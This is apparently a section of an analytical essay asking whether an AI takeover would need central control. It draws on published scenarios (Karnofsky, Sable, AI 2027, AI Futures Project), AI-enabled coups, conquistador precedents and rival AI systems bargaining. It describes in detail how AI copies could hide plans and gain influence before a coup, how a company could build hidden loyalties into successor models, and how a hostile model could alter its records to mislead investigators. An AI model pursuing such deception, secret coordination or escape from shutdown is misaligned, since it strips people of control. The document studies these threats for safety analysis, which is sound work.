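An AI system that seized the Earth would not have to govern other star systems, and might not have to govern much of the Earth. The argument from limits assumes that an AI takeover needs central control. Winning power, keeping it and using it place different demands on communication, so this section tests the assumption against each in turn. The times in the table are rough.

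| Stage | What the AI system has to do | Time available | Control that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining a decisive advantage | Become so strong that nobody can stop it | Months or years of preparation, then perhaps hours or days of open conflict | Delegation to copies that share a plan |
| Preventing recovery | Find and stop anyone who could become a serious rival | Days to years, but seconds in a contest between programs | Central enforcement |
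| Running what remains | Produce whatever it wants | Hours to decades | Central planning, markets or delegation |

No stage of a takeover requires real-time command of the whole world. In fast fighting, local copies of the AI could make the quickest decisions, much as soldiers aim their own rifles without waiting for headquarters. A loose coalition might win the advantage, and a market might run the economy afterwards. The claim that a takeover needs central control is most convincing for keeping opponents from recovering, because two enforcers who disagreed about whom to stop would soon become rivals.

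### How united the attackers have to be

Published scenarios vary widely in how much coordination they assume among AI systems. In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022), the writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no smarter than people could win through their numbers. He relies on an estimate that training the first human-level system would take about 10³⁰ operations, and that each copy would then need 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained it could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces.

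Karnofsky assumes that these copies would work together against humanity, so his essay is about what they could do together, not whether they would cooperate. The takeover he describes needs only fairly loose coordination. Like the supporters of a revolution, the copies would mostly behave themselves until they saw a good chance to act together. They would need somewhere safe from being switched off, but they could spread across many such places.

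*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a tightly coordinated fictional AI system called Sable. It runs on 200,000 chips that share memories and whatever they learn. Each chip produces a hundred thoughts a second. A signal can travel 2,000 kilometres through fibre in the hundredth of a second between thoughts, so Sable could think as one mind across a large country. If it spread around the world, its most distant parts would be ten thoughts out of date with each other.

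The Sable story does not seem to depend on the AI being a single mind. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a video version replaced the single mind with many separate copies, partly to make Sable more like current models. It also argues that a dangerous scenario does not necessarily require a major design breakthrough. However, a retelling can't prove that separate copies would succeed in reality.

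*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two co-authors, falls between these two. By late 2027 in the story, 400,000 copies of a model called Agent-5 share a memory bank and work as a "near-perfect hive mind". Some copies run in isolation on secure government computers, so the others cannot communicate freely with them.

Secrecy probably requires more unity than fighting does. If each of 400,000 copies independently has a one in a million chance of revealing the plan each month, the chance that at least one reveals it is 33 per cent in the first month and 99 per cent within a year. Faster links would not reduce this risk. To keep the plan secret, either the copies would have to be extraordinarily loyal or only a few of them could know it.

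But the plan might survive exposure. In *AI 2027*, researchers find evidence that Agent-5's predecessor is working against them, and someone leaks their memo to a newspaper. The company's leaders are reluctant to stop because the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and in the version of the story that ends in disaster, they carry on.

### The pace of the scenarios

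In that version, the AI system, Agent-5, could plausibly attempt an open coup by the end of 2027, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it spends more than two years gaining influence instead, mostly by giving good advice and trading favours. The United States and China set up special economic zones where AI systems plan production, and by the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month. The final attack on humanity comes in mid-2030.

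A delay of a fifth of a second would make no difference to any of this. The closest thing to real-time command is on the building sites, where Agent-5 instructs human workers in every detail through their phones and glasses, and the workers would not notice the delay.

The paper describes its account of the later years as guesswork, and other writers could imagine a faster contest. But communication limits are less likely to prevent a slow takeover, because the AI system has time to send every message it needs.

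### Coups and people who stand aside

Attackers also need less coordination if their opponents fail to coordinate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a few people could use AI to seize a country. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

Suppose a plotter controls two of an army's ten equal units. The other eight could easily win together, but any one that resisted alone would be outnumbered two to one. Each commander waits to see what the others do, and if they all wait, the plotter wins. Plotters therefore try to make their success look inevitable. The plotter's two units have already agreed on a plan, while the defenders still have to agree on one, which is something like the two generals' problem.

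At present, a plotter has to persuade soldiers and officials to take part, and they can refuse. Forethought argues that AI could remove this check by replacing them with systems loyal to one person. A company's chief executive could also have one generation of AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next, and that loyalty could eventually reach the army without further orders.

In such a coup, central control already exists because the state built it for its own purposes. Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Requiring several officials to approve an order adds some delay, which in this case helps protect against a coup.

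### Conquerors who fought each other

History offers some evidence about whether conquerors have to be united. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, points out that Spanish and Portuguese adventurers conquered large regions in the early sixteenth century while fighting among themselves:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, against the orders of his superiors. The Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors.
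- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. He and his fellow conquerors later fought a civil war in Peru while they were still putting down local rebellions.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He took Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small AI system might take over the world without godlike technology, and that several AI systems might do so while competing fiercely. He says he is not a historian. When readers objected that smallpox explained much of the conquerors' success, he limited the claim to times of chaos, then withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories. Epidemics struck both the Aztecs and the Incas during the conquests, so those two cases remain hard to interpret. Afonso's case is easier to interpret because neither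 plague nor civil war explains his success, but he sought to control only ports.

The conquerors also had a great deal of local help. At the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, many of whom had their own reasons to want the Aztecs defeated. Kokotajlo made these alliances central to a talk later in 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He described conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings more allies for the next battle, and the winner needs to become the leader whom everyone expects everyone else to obey.

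This makes the precedent less reassuring, because an AI system could begin with very little power of its own and rely on people for the rest, for example by advising one side in a human conflict. It is also more reassuring in one respect, because the system would depend on those people until it could replace them, and they might change sides, just as some of Cortés's allies abandoned him.

Spanish control was also thin for a long time. A reader explained in the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk that the Spaniards at first did not speak the local languages, ruled through local elites, and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. The last native rebellion in Mexico ended in 1933. Spain still extracted so much silver and gold that prices rose across Europe. A conqueror can extract resources without directing, or even understanding, most of what its subjects do.

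Another reader observed that large premodern empires seldom grew beyond about 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached roughly 110 million, split within a generation. This supports the weaker conclusion of the argument from limits, that central control is unstable. But the Mongols split in a war of succession, which an AI system that kept a saved copy of its original version might avoid.

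### Whether rival AI systems would check each other

Kokotajlo admits that the Spaniards were presumably united "in the ways that mattered". European powers were often united in this way when they dealt with outsiders. In 1900, eight rival powers sent a joint force to put down the Boxer uprising in China. Within two decades, all eight had fought in the First World War, some on opposite sides.

Divisions among AI systems protect people only if they are greater than the divisions between AI systems and people. Suppose two AI systems each hold 30 per cent of the world's power and people hold 40 per cent, so that any two of the three can defeat the third. People are safe as long as at least one AI system would rather make a deal with them than with the other AI system. But the AI systems may trust each other's promises more than any human government's if they can inspect each other's goals or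 build a joint successor.

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren (2026) contrasts a world in which one AI system wins with one in which many continue to compete and cooperate. Beren thinks the second could remain fairly stable even if AI advanced very quickly. No single centre would take over in that world, though people's share of power could still shrink.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) combines the two possibilities in a more detailed story. One AI system on humanity's side faces two whose goals are hostile to humanity's. The hostile systems put their chance of winning a war at only 10 per cent, so they bargain. Under the deal, people keep the Earth, but the hostile systems get three-quarters of the rest of the universe.

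None of the parties trusts the others to keep the bargain, so governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and inspectors watch the rest. Within a year, factories make new chips that can run only one program, a jointly designed AI system that enforces the terms. The rivals' efforts to check one another thus produce a central enforcer much like Bostrom's singleton.

How a story ends is weak evidence. The scenario's main author first tried an ending without a shared enforcer, then one in which the enforcer protected the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, and the author was unsure whether this reflected reality or a lack of imagination. Still, the underlying reason for a shared enforcer is plausible. A balance of power is burdensome when any party might suddenly pull ahead, and a shared enforcer is one way to relieve that burden.

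### Losing influence without a conqueror

People could also lose control of the world without any AI system trying to take it. Suppose every company and government office independently hands a tenth of its remaining human decisions to AI systems each year, because the systems are cheaper or better. After twenty years, people would make only about 12 per cent of the decisions they made at the start. This could happen without anyone ordering it and without the AI systems communicating with each other.

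Political power might follow economic power. Forethought compares the effect to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes become less accountable to their citizens. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered.

This outcome could be as hard to escape as a singleton, even though no single agency would be in charge. A company that went back to human managers might lose customers to competitors that did not, so people would have to act together to reverse the change. The difficulty of coordinating across the world would hinder them, and there would be no headquarters to shut down. AI does not need central control to displace people in this way.

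### Cut links and false reports

In an open conflict, both sides would attack each other's communications. Cutting cables would stop an AI system's copies from changing their plans together, but it would not remove the copies. If they were running at 1,000 hidden sites and defenders had a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, ten sites would survive on average. Those ten might have too little computing power to do much harm, unless the defenders relaxed and let them grow.

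More subtly, an enemy could feed an AI system false reports. A digital signature can prove which copy of the system sent a message, but not that the message is true, so a captured copy could sign false reports. The system would have to compare reports from several sources before acting, which takes time.

People face the same problem, and may have fewer independent sources if they rely on AI systems to tell them what is happening. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the US government has two leading models investigate each other. The hostile one has already altered its own records and points out anything suspicious about the honest one, so human experts cannot be sure which to believe.

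Defenders are also slow to decide. A committee that debates for thirty days takes about 13 million times as long as a signal's trip around the world and back. By mid-2028 in the scenario *AI 2027*, the Agent-5 collective has experienced a century of subjective time in six months. At that rate, the committee's month would seem to the collective to last more than sixteen years. This gap is wider than the one in Aguirre's example of a slow chief executive.

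Governments could save time by deciding in advance how to respond to an attack. A rule that shut down every large data centre at the first sign of one would take effect within minutes. But a false alarm would be very expensive, and an enemy might trigger one to make people abandon the rule.

### Fast orders and old information

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how quickly people can already act with AI's help. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds.

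One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's statement that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, and that he said a human makes the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so nobody outside the investigation can say with confidence what went wrong.

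If the press accounts are right, slow communication was not the cause. When someone acts on a fact, its age is the time since anyone last checked it plus the time it spent in transit. If someone last checked a building a year ago, cutting the transmission time from an hour to a second would make the information about 0.01 per cent fresher. A faster chain of command would only let people act on old information sooner and leave less time for anyone to question it.

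An AI system fighting for power would also have poor information, and its mistakes could turn potential allies against it. But poor information would restrain it much less if it did not care whom it killed, because it would have less reason to slow down and check.

### Banning rivals compared with running an economy

Once an AI system had won, it could try to direct the whole economy or only ban rival AI projects, and a ban would require far less communication. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a dangerous rival needs a large data centre for 90 days and the world has 10,000 sites that are large enough. If each site sends the central AI system ten 16-bit readings a minute, the system receives 1.6 million bits a minute. If the system instead runs the economy by collecting 1,000 such readings a minute from each of 200 million workplaces, it receives 3.2 trillion bits a minute, which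 is two million times as much. The difference would still be large if these numbers changed substantially.

| | Banning rival AI projects | Directing the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| Sites to watch | 10,000 | 200 million |
| Data to collect | 27 kilobits per second | 53 gigabits per second |
| Time to respond | Up to 90 days | Seconds to years, depending on the product |
| Result of one error | Possibly a rival strong enough to end its rule | Usually some waste or a shortage |

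Directing the economy takes two million times as much data as enforcement, but that is still only about one forty-thousandth of the world's international internet bandwidth. It is harder to get the knowledge Hayek described, which the data leave out. An enforcer can ignore most of that knowledge.

The enforcer also has much more time than a planner, but it can tolerate fewer mistakes. A planner that misallocates 1 per cent of the world's steel loses some steel, while an enforcer that overlooks one rival may lose everything.

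Repeated checks help a great deal. Suppose people start ten secret projects a year, each project takes 90 days, and a daily check has a 10 per cent chance of noticing each one. Each project would have about a 1 in 13,000 chance of escaping all 90 checks. Over a century, the chance that at least one of the thousand projects went unnoticed would be about 7 per cent.

This assumes that each check is an independent chance to detect a project. If one project in a hundred were hidden from every instrument, checking it every hour would be useless, and a rival would succeed about once every ten years. An enforcer therefore has its own version of the problem of dispersed knowledge, because somebody is trying to hide the few facts it needs.

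Technical progress would make enforcement even harder. If better methods cut the training time from 90 days to nine, a project would have a 39 per cent chance of escaping the daily checks. If they also let a rival use smaller data centres, the enforcer might have to watch a million sites instead of 10,000. A false alarm rate of one in a thousand would then produce 1,000 needless inspections a day instead of ten.

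The treaty in the AI Futures Project scenario avoids some of this by accepting a little uncertainty and changing the hardware. In the first months, intelligence agencies hope to keep undeclared computing power below 5 per cent of the total, on the theory that a rival with so little could not catch up quickly. Later, the new chips can run only the enforcer. An AI system that used the same method could mostly monitor the factories that make advanced chips, which are far fewer than the data centres that use them. It would still have to find the old chips or wait for them to wear out.
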